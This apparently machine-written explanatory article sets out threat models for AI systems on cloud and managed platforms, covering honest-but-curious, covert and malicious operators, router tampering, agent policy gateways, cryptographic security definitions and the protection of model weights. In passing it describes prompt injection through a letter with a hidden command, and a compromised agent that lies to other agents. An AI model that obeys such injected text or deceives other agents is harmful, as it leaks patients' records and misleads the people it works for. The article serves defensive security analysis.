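# Honest-but-curious and malicious infrastructure operators: threat models for AI systems on cloud and managed platforms

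## Who runs a hosted AI service and what each party can touch

A hosted AI service runs a model, or software built around one, on computers that its customers do not control and that its developer often does not control either. Customers reach the service over a network and pay for use. There may be a software vendor, a reseller, a company that hosts the model and a cloud provider that rents out the machines between the customer and the hardware. An operator is any party that runs infrastructure under the service, including the party's staff and anyone who has taken over its systems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes insiders at the cloud provider or developer who use privileged access to read sensitive data, edit configuration files or change the model.

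Every security design for a hosted AI service rests on an assumption about how operators will behave, whether or not its designers write it down. An honest-but-curious operator does its job as agreed but tries to learn what it can from whatever it handles. A malicious operator may also alter, drop or replace what it handles. Protection that is adequate against an honest-but-curious operator can therefore be worthless against a malicious one, and how much that matters depends on what each operator has access to.

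A hypothetical clinic uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. Each step, such as a database query or an outgoing email, is a tool call. The clinic built its agent on a managed platform, a cloud service that supplies the model, the software that runs the agent and the connections to other systems. No patient record may leave the clinic without a clinician's approval. The platform runs a gateway that enforces this rule by checking all the agent's tool calls. A receptionist asks the agent to send a patient's cardiology notes to a hospital.

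### The path of one request

The request goes from the receptionist's computer to the application, the program behind the chat window. The application identifies the logged-in user, fetches the notes, adds standing instructions for the model and combines everything into one text, the prompt. It holds all of this as readable plaintext and can write any of it to a log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, from the chip maker's guide to running models on machines whose owner should not be able to read them, lists logging by the application among the things the hardware does not prevent.

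Many applications then pass the prompt to a router, a service that offers many models behind a single address. Developers use routers to manage keys, reduce cost and fall back on a second model when the first fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Some routers are resellers, which buy access from the model's provider and sell it on. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the client's encrypted session ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider, so the complete request and reply exist in the router's memory as plaintext. The router also holds the credentials for the account with the provider, while the customer has only a key that the router issued.

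The router also controls much of what happens to a request. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of these services. They report that the customer gives the router the name of the desired model, the messages, the instructions, the tool permissions and the settings. The router chooses a supplier, decides what to forward, and returns an answer with a model name and a usage count that it also controls. Customers usually cannot inspect what the router sent to the supplier. If a request passes through several intermediaries, a bad answer may show that something went wrong but not at which one. The clinic uses a managed platform, so it may have no separate router, in which case the platform does this brokering itself.

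The next party, the model host, loads the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs the prompt through them, which ordinarily requires both to be in readable form. The host also sets which version of the model answers, which filters apply and what the logs record. It may not be the company that made the model, so the clinic can't tell who holds its patients' notes just from knowing that the model is Claude. On Bedrock, the managed model platform of Amazon's cloud business AWS, AWS copies the model developer's software into accounts that it owns and the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore sees neither the logs nor customers' prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

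The list of parties who can read prompts can also change. Under the June 2026 text of AWS's *Data retention*, prompts to Claude Fable 5 went to its developer, Anthropic, for up to 30 days. Under the present text, AWS keeps prompts and replies for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, may review them, and does not share them with Anthropic. Customers must opt in to this arrangement before they can use these models. The policy change altered who could read the text without requiring any change to the code of an agent built on the model.

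The model host runs on a cloud provider's computers. The provider commonly uses a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes the hypervisor as the component that manages the guest systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the hardware. NIST lists processors, graphics chips, memory, network and storage among the resources it shares out. Root access, by contrast, means full administrative rights over one operating system. A root user can normally read every file there, stop any program and edit the local logs. The hypervisor runs beneath the operating system, and whoever controls it can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory without logging in. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware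 protection for agents, places a malicious infrastructure operator in this position, with the power to modify that memory, intercept unencrypted traffic and manipulate scheduling as well.

Cloud providers encrypt data in transit, which protects it on the network, and at rest, which protects it on disk. In *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promises encryption in transit for every connection and requires encryption at rest for data stored to customise a model. A thief who taps the cable or steals the disk gets nothing readable. But if the platform holds the key, encryption at rest doesn't protect the clinic from the platform. Neither kind of encryption covers data in use, meaning the copy in memory while a program works on it, so the party that controls the hypervisor can read that copy. Some newer processors isolate memory from the hypervisor, which narrows this gap.

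The lowest layer is the hardware, including its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the machine), cables and power switch. NVIDIA acknowledges that even when the memory is protected, the platform operator can power the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the workload.

The reply then passes back through the same parties. A person reading a chat reply may doubt it, but an agent's reply can contain a tool call, which software executes. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent cannot verify whether a router returned the provider's exact response or a substitute, and that a coding agent's commands carry the same authority as the developer whose machine they run on. In the clinic, the reply contains an instruction to send certain notes to a certain address, and the gateway is the last point at which that instruction can be blocked.

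### What there is to lose

The clinic's first concern is keeping its prompts confidential, because they contain medical notes. The model's developer worries about the weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. The parties also have reason to distrust one another. In NVIDIA's division of roles, the data owner does not get readable weights, the model's developer does not get the customer's data stores or operational logs, and the platform operator gets neither the weights nor the contents of memory. An agent has additional secrets, which Forough and colleagues say include the credentials it uses to log in to other services, its conversation history, its long-term memory and the details of its tool calls.

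Even when encryption works perfectly and hides the content of messages, it leaves metadata visible. Xie and colleagues built a router whose host cannot read the messages, but they list what the host can still observe, including the lengths of the request and reply, their timing, the rhythm in which the reply streams back, failures and retries, the account, the provider, network addresses, and the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure usage). The clinic's platform operator would therefore still know when the agent was busy and roughly how much it read.

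Integrity is separate from secrecy, since an operator can keep every note secret and still swap the clinic's chosen model for a cheaper one. Integrity requires that the chosen model is the one answering, that it works under the instructions and rules the clinic set, and that nobody changes the reply on the way.

Customers also depend on the operator to keep accurate logs, which they need to find out what else it has done. Wu and colleagues found that, for identical requests, five of the 20 relays they studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At the six services where the researchers could check account balances, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, and at one of them the charges included the unexplained extra tokens. Comparing an operator's records with each other shows only whether they are consistent, so the researchers could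 not tell from the bill and the usage record whether the relay had added text to the prompt or counted tokens differently. The study does not accuse any relay of malice.

Whoever runs the machine still controls availability. If the agent stops, the clinic's letters go out late. The effect of a stopped gateway is harder to judge because it depends on whether the gateway fails closed and sends nothing, or fails open and sends everything.

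### Why a managed platform sees more than a rented machine

The clinic could have rented a bare machine, a whole physical computer with none of the provider's software between the hardware and the customer's operating system, and installed everything itself. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the layers of an AI system between provider and customer differently for each kind of service. On rented infrastructure, the customer is responsible for the application, the platform software and the model. On a managed model platform, the provider supplies a catalogue of models, the computers and gateways, and basic filters. On a managed agent platform, the provider also supplies the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the connectors to outside tools, the monitoring dashboards and the mechanism by which a human can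 intervene. Microsoft also divides responsibility according to whether the customer buys finished software, a platform or bare infrastructure.

CoSAI addresses who is accountable when a component fails. Access is a different question, but the answer is easy to infer from who is accountable. Software that coordinates an agent's steps has to read them, and software that manages an agent's memory has to store it. On a bare machine, the provider would have to tamper with firmware or attach equipment to the computer to see a prompt. On a managed platform, the provider's software receives the prompt as part of normal operation. A rented virtual machine falls between the two, because the customer installs the software but the provider's hypervisor runs underneath it.

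| | Rented bare machine | Managed model platform | Managed agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Inside software the customer installed | Plaintext in the provider's software | Plaintext in the provider's software, with agent memory and tool results |
| Model weights | Customer's copy | Provider's copy | Provider's copy |
| Rules on what the agent may do | Customer's software | Customer's software, plus the provider's basic filters | Provider's gateway, applying rules the customer writes |
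| Logs | Customer writes them | Provider writes those for model calls | Provider writes most of them, including those of approvals |
| Power and network | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Platforms limit what their own staff can access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for Bedrock, with exceptions for detecting abuse, including retention of Fable traffic. AWS also leaves detailed logging of a customer's model calls off until the customer turns it on. These measures restrict what employees can look at and what the service stores, but AWS's software still handles the plaintext. The clinic depends on AWS or an auditor for an account of how that software behaves.

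### The clinic's rule

Cloud providers sell gateways like the clinic's. AWS announced the general release of one on 3 March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the gateway intercepts each tool call that passes through it, checks the call against the customer's own rules, allows or refuses it, and logs the decision. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a similar product, which handles all traffic entering and leaving an agent, terminates encrypted connections, applies policy and generates the activity records.

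"Approval first" is harder to enforce than a plain ban because the gateway needs a record of earlier actions. AWS's policy language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately and cannot describe a sequence, but an extension called Dogwood can (InfoQ, August 2026). The sample rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. The clinic's rule works the same way, with a patient record in place of the shares. When the clinician presses a button to approve, the approval passes through the gateway as a separate action, and the policy engine stores it in the session's history. When the agent later tries to send the notes, the engine searches that history for an approval of that record within the permitted window, which is at most 24 hours, and refuses the call if it finds none.

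AWS puts the check outside the agent's code because a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction. A letter with a hidden command might cause the agent to try to send out records, but the request would still have to pass through the gateway, which the model doesn't control. But the clinic then depends on the platform to enforce its rule. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, and NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware and firmware as well as software. For the clinic's rule, it includes the gateway, the policy engine, the stored history, the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine, all of which the platform runs. The clinic contributes only the wording of the rule and the clinician's click, and AWS's sample records the click only as a field with the value "true" in a history that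 the platform keeps. The policy engine also has a LOG_ONLY mode for testing new rules, in which it records what it would have decided but blocks nothing.

If the platform only watches, it may read the cardiology notes, which is a serious matter for the patient, but the clinic's rule that notes stay where they are without an approval still holds. If the platform may also interfere, nothing enforces that rule. The gateway can let the notes through unapproved, or the history can contain an approval that no clinician gave, and the clinic can only check afterwards by reading the platform's own log. The clinic therefore has to decide which kind of platform to assume.

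## Honest-but-curious, covert and malicious: the definitions and when each assumption holds

The two assumptions come from secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography that studies how people who distrust one another can compute something together while keeping their data private. For example, two hospitals might want to count the patients they have in common without showing each other their patient lists. The protocol specifies what each hospital computes, what it sends and when. Cryptographers suppose that an adversary controls one of the parties and ask what that adversary could gain, which depends heavily on whether it follows the protocol.

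### Semi-honest security

Oded Goldreich's *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, a manuscript first released in 1998, defines a semi-honest party as one that follows the protocol but keeps a record of all its intermediate computations. Such a party is also called "honest-but-curious" or "passive". The record, which cryptographers call the party's view, consists of its input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. Afterwards the party may analyse its view in any way that a computer can complete in reasonable time.

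A protocol is secure against such a party if the view teaches it nothing beyond its own input and output. To make this precise, Goldreich uses a simulator, an efficient program that receives only the party's input and output and has to produce a fake view. If no efficient test can tell the fake view from a real one, the party could have made up the messages by itself, so it learned nothing from them. Let hospital A hold the list x and hospital B the list y. Write f(x, y) for the output that A is supposed to get, and view(x, y) for A's view of a real run. The protocol protects B from a semi-honest A if some simulator S satisfies

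S(x, f(x, y)) ≈ view(x, y)

for all lists x and y of equal length, where ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart. B needs a simulator of its own.

Comparing only the view works when the inputs determine the output, but fails when the output is random. Suppose that A should receive a random number and B should receive nothing. If A draws the number and sends B a copy, B learns A's output, but the protocol still meets the definition because a simulator can reproduce B's view by drawing a random number itself. Goldreich's general definition rules out this protocol by comparing the view together with the other party's output.

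The clinic's platform should learn nothing about the cardiology notes, so a simulator would have to fake the platform's view without seeing them. This is impossible on an ordinary managed platform because the view includes the notes in plaintext. Conventional hosting therefore does not provide semi-honest security in the cryptographer's sense. People who call their cloud provider "honest-but-curious" usually use the term more loosely, to mean that they expect the provider to do the work correctly and would prefer it not to read the data.

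Goldreich thinks the honest-but-curious assumption is realistic in many settings because a protocol may run deep inside a complicated application. Altering that application can be harder than copying some of its memory, which the operating system may do anyway. This reasoning fits someone who runs another company's software, but it fits a cloud operator badly because the operator writes much of the software itself and updates it routinely.

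In cryptography, a "protocol" is a fixed program, but the clinic's agreement with its platform is a set of terms that the platform can revise, as AWS did when it changed who could review Fable traffic. An operator that reads prompts under terms that allow review is following the agreed protocol.

### Malicious security

A malicious party may do anything that is computationally feasible, including lying about its input. Cryptographers handle this by comparing two worlds. In the ideal world, each party gives its input to a trusted third party whom nobody can corrupt, and who computes the results and hands them out. In the real world there is no such person, and the parties run the protocol among themselves. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary A in the real world, some efficient adversary S in the ideal world can achieve the same effect:

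IDEAL(S) ≈ REAL(A)

Each side represents everything the honest parties and the adversary output at the end. A secure protocol gives the adversary no more options in the real world than in the ideal world, where it has few.

According to *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, no protocol, even one with full malicious security, can stop a party from refusing to take part, replacing its own input, or quitting early, perhaps just after it has received its own result. Refusing and quitting are availability problems that hosted services already have. Replacing the input is a less obvious danger. A model host's input is the weights, so such a protocol allows the host to quietly load a cheaper model. The manuscript notes that parties can prevent such replacement if they can verify one another's inputs. For a hosted model, the customer would need a fixed reference for the weights, such as a published cryptographic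 hash, and a protocol that ties the computation to it.

Some tasks are trivial if everyone is semi-honest and hard otherwise. If two semi-honest parties need a fair coin toss, one can toss a coin and announce the result. If one needs to prove a statement to the other, asserting it is enough. The clinic's approval log is such an assertion, so it proves an approval only if the platform follows the protocol.

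### A secure protocol that fails when the server deviates

*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes a machine learning protocol that is safe against semi-honest parties but fails if the server makes one substitution. A client has private data, a provider owns a model, and an outside server supplies the computing power. The client encrypts its data and the provider encrypts its model, each under its own key. They use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the answer requires both keys. The provider applies its key without being able to read the answer, and the client then applies its own key and reads it.

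A protocol by Chen and colleagues protects both the client's data and the provider's model if the server is honest-but-curious. But a malicious server working with a dishonest client can return the encrypted model parameters instead of the encrypted answer. The provider cannot notice, because the protocol hides the answer to keep the client's data private, so it helps to decrypt its own model for the client. According to Sperling and Kulkarni, the server and client could repeat this attack without being detected until they had all the parameters. The attack requires control of the server and one cooperating client, but it doesn't require breaking any encryption.

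Their repair lets the provider check the server's work. Each encrypted message holds a long row of numbers, so the provider reserves some positions for a test calculation whose answer it already knows and mixes them in with the client's data. The server cannot tell which positions are tests. The provider asks the client for a hash of the test results and won't help decrypt the real answer if the hash is wrong. For a model with 32,000 parameters, Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance of failure at 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸, with the check using 0.2% of the batching capacity. Language models have billions of parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the overhead of protecting one. The earlier protocol's security claim was correct, but it did not cover a server that returns something other than the correct result.

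Private-inference research has often claimed security only against honest-but-curious parties. *XONN* (2019), a system for running neural networks on private data, assumes such parties, as did all its leading competitors, and describes this as the standard security model in the literature. Protection against malicious parties usually requires more computation.

### The covert adversary

Many companies would not cheat if they expected to get caught, but might if they were sure of getting away with it. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a definition for such parties in 2007. A covert adversary may deviate in any way, but the protocol guarantees that the honest parties will detect cheating with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor.

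"Security Against Covert Adversaries" rejects two simpler definitions, for reasons that also apply to audits of cloud services. The first defines a covert adversary as a party whose messages no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones. This doesn't help if nobody runs the test, and it offers no protection from an adversary that accepts a one-in-a-million risk of exposure. Such an adversary might learn everyone's inputs on every run. The second definition requires the honest parties to catch any cheating adversary with a fixed probability, such as one half. That is impossible if the adversary cheats in only one run out of a hundred, because there is nothing to catch in the other ninety-nine.

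The final definition requires the chance of being caught to be at least ε times the chance that the adversary cheats successfully. The protocol itself must detect the cheating, and it must practically never accuse an honest party. In Aumann and Lindell's basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens and inspects one at random. A party that has rigged one copy gets caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

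The definition has three versions. The weakest lets the adversary decide whether to cheat after learning something about the other parties' data, so it can cheat only when the data is valuable. In the intermediate version, the adversary must decide in advance, but it may learn the others' inputs even if they catch it. In the strongest version, an adversary caught cheating learns nothing, and if ε is 1 this is equivalent to malicious security. An audit that finds in March that someone disabled the clinic's gateway in January falls far short of the strongest version, because the notes have already left the clinic.

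### When cheating pays

How high ε needs to be depends on what the operator stands to win and lose. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, work this out for a party that maximises its expected payoff. Let H be the payoff from behaving honestly, C the payoff from cheating successfully and F the payoff from cheating and getting caught. A cheat can expect εF + (1 − ε)C, so honesty is the better choice when

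ε > (C − H) / (C − F)

The formula is easier to use when written in terms of the gain from successful cheating, G = C − H, and the loss from getting caught, L = H − F. The denominator is then G + L, and cheating has a higher expected payoff than honesty as long as ε is below G/(G + L).

Suppose an operator would gain $1 million by altering a customer's service undetected, but would lose $50 million in business and fines if caught. It can expect to profit from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 1/51, or about 2%. With a 1% chance of detection, its expected gain is $490,000. With a 2% chance, its expected loss is $20,000.

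This calculation assumes that an operator forfeits its gain when caught. An operator that has already sold the clinic's notes may keep the money, in which case the threshold rises to G/L. That makes almost no difference in the example, but if the gain and the penalty are equal, the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 100%.

Large penalties do not make up for a negligible chance of detection. If the chance is one in a million, the penalty has to be about $1 trillion to cancel a gain of $1 million. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough. The customer therefore needs a trace, meaning evidence of a deviation, held by someone the operator does not control. The provider in Sperling and Kulkarni's attack had no trace before they added the test positions. The clinic has none if the platform both waives the approval rule and writes the log.

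Repeated cheating is easier to deter than a single deviation. If each altered request carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of discovery, an operator that alters 20,000 requests has about a 2% chance of being caught. An operator that swaps in a cheaper model to save money must deviate many times, so even weak checks can add up to a meaningful risk of discovery, but they will probably miss an operator that sends one patient's file to one buyer.

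The penalty also depends on whether anyone believes the customer. Asharov and Orlandi point out that under the basic covert definition, a party that catches a cheat cannot convince a judge, because it could have forged the record of the exchange. They worry particularly about disputes between a very powerful company and an ordinary citizen. If only the clinic knows what happened, the platform loses only one customer. If that customer is worth $200,000, the threshold for the same $1 million gain rises from 2% to 83%.

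Asharov and Orlandi's protocol gives the honest party a certificate of cheating that anyone can check and nobody can forge against an innocent party. Signing every message is not enough, because a cheat facing exposure can stop responding before it signs anything incriminating. The protocol therefore makes each party commit to its answers before it knows which one the other side will inspect. The certificate must also not reveal the victim's secrets. Otherwise, a clinic might have to publish a prompt containing a patient's notes to prove tampering.

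### The case for assuming honesty

In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) defend the honest-but-curious assumption for today's cloud providers. They built Talaria, a system that hides prompts and replies from the provider running the model. Talaria handles the readable text in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from the provider, and sends the heavy multiplications to the provider's ordinary GPUs. Before sending a table of numbers E, the virtual machine adds a random mask M. The provider multiplies the sum by its weights W and returns EW + MW. The virtual machine then subtracts MW to get EW. A calculation done at setup lets it work out MW without learning W.

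In their tests, an attack that tries to reconstruct the text from these numbers recovered over 97% of the words and word fragments without protection, and about 1.3% with Talaria. Those results concern a provider that only observes the data. The arithmetic does not check that the provider multiplied by W. If the provider used other weights, the protected machine would still subtract MW and continue with a wrong result.

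Huang and colleagues accept this limit because they think a cloud provider has strong reasons to follow the protocol. Its business depends on customers' trust, which "any detected malicious tampering" would destroy. They also argue that hardware safeguards already restrict what providers can do, and that most earlier research on confidential inference makes the same assumption. The precedent shows only that the assumption is common. The hardware argument is weaker than it looks, because Huang and colleagues exclude a provider that bypasses those safeguards.

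The most serious reason to expect an operator not to tamper is the risk to its reputation, which is the deterrence calculation with a very large L. This argument is persuasive when a company's management would have to approve the tampering and many customers would have a chance to notice it. A large cloud company has a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain from rewriting a clinic's letters. But the argument only works if someone can detect the tampering and if the operator acts as a single decision-maker who collects the gain and suffers the loss, which is not always the case.

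An employee who takes a bribe to disable the clinic's gateway keeps the money, while the employer suffers most of the reputational damage. The employee risks dismissal and prosecution. If the bribe is $1 million and those consequences are as bad as losing $2 million, the employer's internal controls need to catch the employee more than half the time to deter the bribe. The clinic can't observe those controls, so it has no good way to estimate the chance of being caught.

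An intruder who takes over an operator's systems, as happened in provider breaches in 2026, has the operator's powers without its reputation to protect. If exposed, the intruder may lose only its access, so L can be close to zero and the threshold close to 100%. Many intruders only want to copy data. A design that withstands an honest-but-curious operator can be adequate against them, but it gives no assurance against intruders who want to change something. Huang and colleagues state that Talaria does not defend against a compromised provider.

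A **legally compelled operator** has an incentive to hand over customer data, because it faces a penalty for refusing. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

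The law has since become the subject of a diplomatic dispute. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported at the end of November that the US secretary of state had told diplomats to defend it. Rubio also warned that French cloud certification and a draft EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, could shut American firms out of some government contracts. The EU proposed the act on 3 June. *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (Tech Times, 2026) describes it as a four-tier scheme whose standards American companies cannot meet because of the CLOUD Act.

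A European data centre does not remove the problem if an American company runs it. Andersen (2026), in *The problem with the "EU Data Boundary"*, argues that ownership matters rather than location. Andersen writes for Runbox, a Norwegian email provider that benefits commercially from this argument, but whether the act applies does depend on who controls the data.

European courts have mostly considered the related question of whether companies may transfer personal data to the United States at all. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework has permitted this since 2023. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe. The case continued, and ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports that the court has let Microsoft join the European Commission in defending the framework. Sævold's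 *Ny dom sår tvil om amerikansk sky* (2026) reports that the campaigner Max Schrems plans another lawsuit after a US Supreme Court ruling. Whatever the courts decide, an operator that holds plaintext will still be technically able to hand it over.

An operator can comply with a disclosure order and remain semi-honest, because it hands over part of its view without altering anything, and the definition does not require a party to keep its view private. The clinic's agent would still need approval to send out the notes, although the authorities would already have them. An order to change the software for one customer would be more serious, because an operator that secretly obeyed it would be malicious in the technical sense, even though it was acting lawfully.

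### Four adversaries, sorted by position

The operator is only one of the parties that might attack a hosted agent. Forough and colleagues distinguish four classes of adversary, A1 to A4, and consider how far confidential computing can protect an agent from each. Confidential computing runs software in hardware-isolated memory and lets a remote party verify this through remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running.

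| Class | What it can do | Example for the clinic | What confidential computing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: external attacker | Supply hostile text and watch the agent's visible behaviour | The sender of a letter with a hidden command | The agent may still obey the command |
| A2: compromised co-tenant | Run software on the same machine and measure its neighbours' effects on shared hardware | Another customer of the platform | Some leakage through timing and memory use |
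| A3: malicious infrastructure operator | Control the hypervisor, the management systems and the hardware configuration | The platform, or an intruder in its systems | Outages, the return of old saved data, and anything that happens after data leaves the protected area |
| A4: compromised agent | Send other agents false information and forged or replayed messages | A hospital's booking agent | An agent with a verified identity can still lie |

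Forough and colleagues rank these classes from weakest to strongest, but the ranking of the strongest classes is doubtful. A compromised booking agent at the hospital cannot read the platform's memory or switch off the clinic's gateway, whereas the platform can do both. It is more useful to treat the classes as positions from which an adversary can act, and to consider separately whether it only watches or also interferes.

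The survey has no class for an operator that only reads. A3 covers both reading and modifying, so a design that withstands A3 is also safe from a curious operator. Treating the two together is a sensible precaution for an engineer, but it is less helpful to a clinic judging its risks, because operators keep logs they should not keep far more often than they forge approvals.

### Passive or active, content or metadata

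Discussions of hosted AI often mix up two distinctions. A passive operator only observes, while an active one also interferes. Either kind may deal with message content or metadata.

| | Content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Passive operator | Reads the cardiology notes | Records when the agent is busy and how long its prompts are |
| Active operator | Changes the address in a tool call | Overstates the number of tokens used, or delays requests so that their timing reveals more |

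On a managed platform, an honest-but-curious operator sees everything, not only metadata. Metadata also interests active attackers. Operators in class A3 can manipulate scheduling, which gives them some influence over the timing patterns they observe. In multi-agent systems, Forough and colleagues also count the pattern of which agent delegates work to which as metadata open to attack.

A formal security proof may not cover metadata. Aumann and Lindell assume that the adversary knows the length of every input. *Secure Multi-Party Computation* restricts the problem to inputs of equal length, since parties that know nothing about each other's input lengths generally cannot run a secure protocol. These assumptions are reasonable in theory, but in the clinic the length of a message may reveal whether it is an appointment reminder or a full cardiology record.

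Encryption does not limit an operator to passive attacks. A platform that cannot read the clinic's messages can still drop them, delay them or redeliver an old one.

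## What an operator can learn without changing anything

An operator that follows the protocol exactly may still keep a copy of everything it handles. On ordinary hosting, that includes the prompts, replies and weights, all readable to anyone who can read the machine's memory. Homomorphic encryption would hide them during the computation, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

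An operator can learn about a customer's software without disturbing the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the data plane, where the software runs, from the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure it. A provider could bar its staff from logging in to a virtual machine but still let them duplicate it. The original would keep answering requests, and the customer would notice nothing.

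The operator of the clinic's platform can read one patient's cardiology notes in a single prompt. From a year of prompts, it could learn which patients see which specialists, which hospitals the clinic works with, and perhaps the passwords that the clinic's agent uses. The operator is still honest-but-curious if it only reads a password, but not if it uses that password to log in to a hospital's booking system.

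A competitor can also use saved replies to train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's outputs among the assets a developer should protect. A router has no access to the weights, but it handles prompts paired with replies from many expensive models.

### Copying the weights

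For the model's developer, the worst thing a curious operator can do is copy the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens once the weights exist. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. An outside thief would have to find both, but a company that already hosts the model has the computing power and usually the architecture.

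Copying is also harder to deter than tampering because it doesn't change the service, so an outsider has almost nothing to detect. The developer has to prevent the copying or rely on the operator's internal controls.

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers a system should withstand. It based them partly on interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Selected requirements |
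|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers, but not insiders | Good industry practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No machines shared with other organisations, and interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, and hardware-isolated memory where available |
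| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, and eight independent layers of defence |

These levels concern only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. RAND excluded integrity, so a high level does not assure the clinic that the right model is answering. The insiders in SL3 are mainly the developer's own employees. RAND treats the cloud provider as a supplier, and the developer has to confirm that any supplier that could access the weights is as secure as the developer itself. SL3 also calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS.

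SL4 requires more than vetting the provider. Third parties must never have access to the weights or to the protected area that holds them, and the developer's hardware must be in at least a separate room. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these conditions, although a more specialised service might. RAND also calls for the weights to be sealed inside a trusted execution environment that resists physical attack, which the GPUs of 2024 did not offer.

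The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. Suppose a model occupies one terabyte and the cables leaving the protected area can carry only 5% of that in a year, the example RAND gives for SL4. A thief would need 20 years to take the whole file. But RAND warns that a compressed copy with four bits per weight may work well enough. If the original uses 16 bits, the copy is a quarter of the size and takes five years. In some designs, a quarter of the model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and taking that much of the compressed copy would require only 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look.

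This limit restrains only operators outside the protected area. A provider that runs the machines holding the weights can copy them to a disk in the same building without using the slow cable.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights.

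In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible. Thiergart and colleagues lead a task force that aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. The draft places the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave has a physical bandwidth limit, and staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted media. The network is for model development, training and internal use. The clinic could not send a request to a model there, so a model that serves the public needs a more exposed copy. The draft also reports that commercial AI chips still fall short, partly because their makers don't aim to defend against physical attacks. A cloud provider has physical access to every chip it hosts.

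A developer that trains its models on rented machines also exposes its methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. Because such methods can fit on a page of notes, a limit designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving will not protect them.

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Developers do not publish the information needed to check this estimate.

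### Whether the cloud provider counts as an attacker

Developers' security policies are often unclear about the staff of their cloud providers. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It includes protections, called ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

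Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, listed criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It also narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

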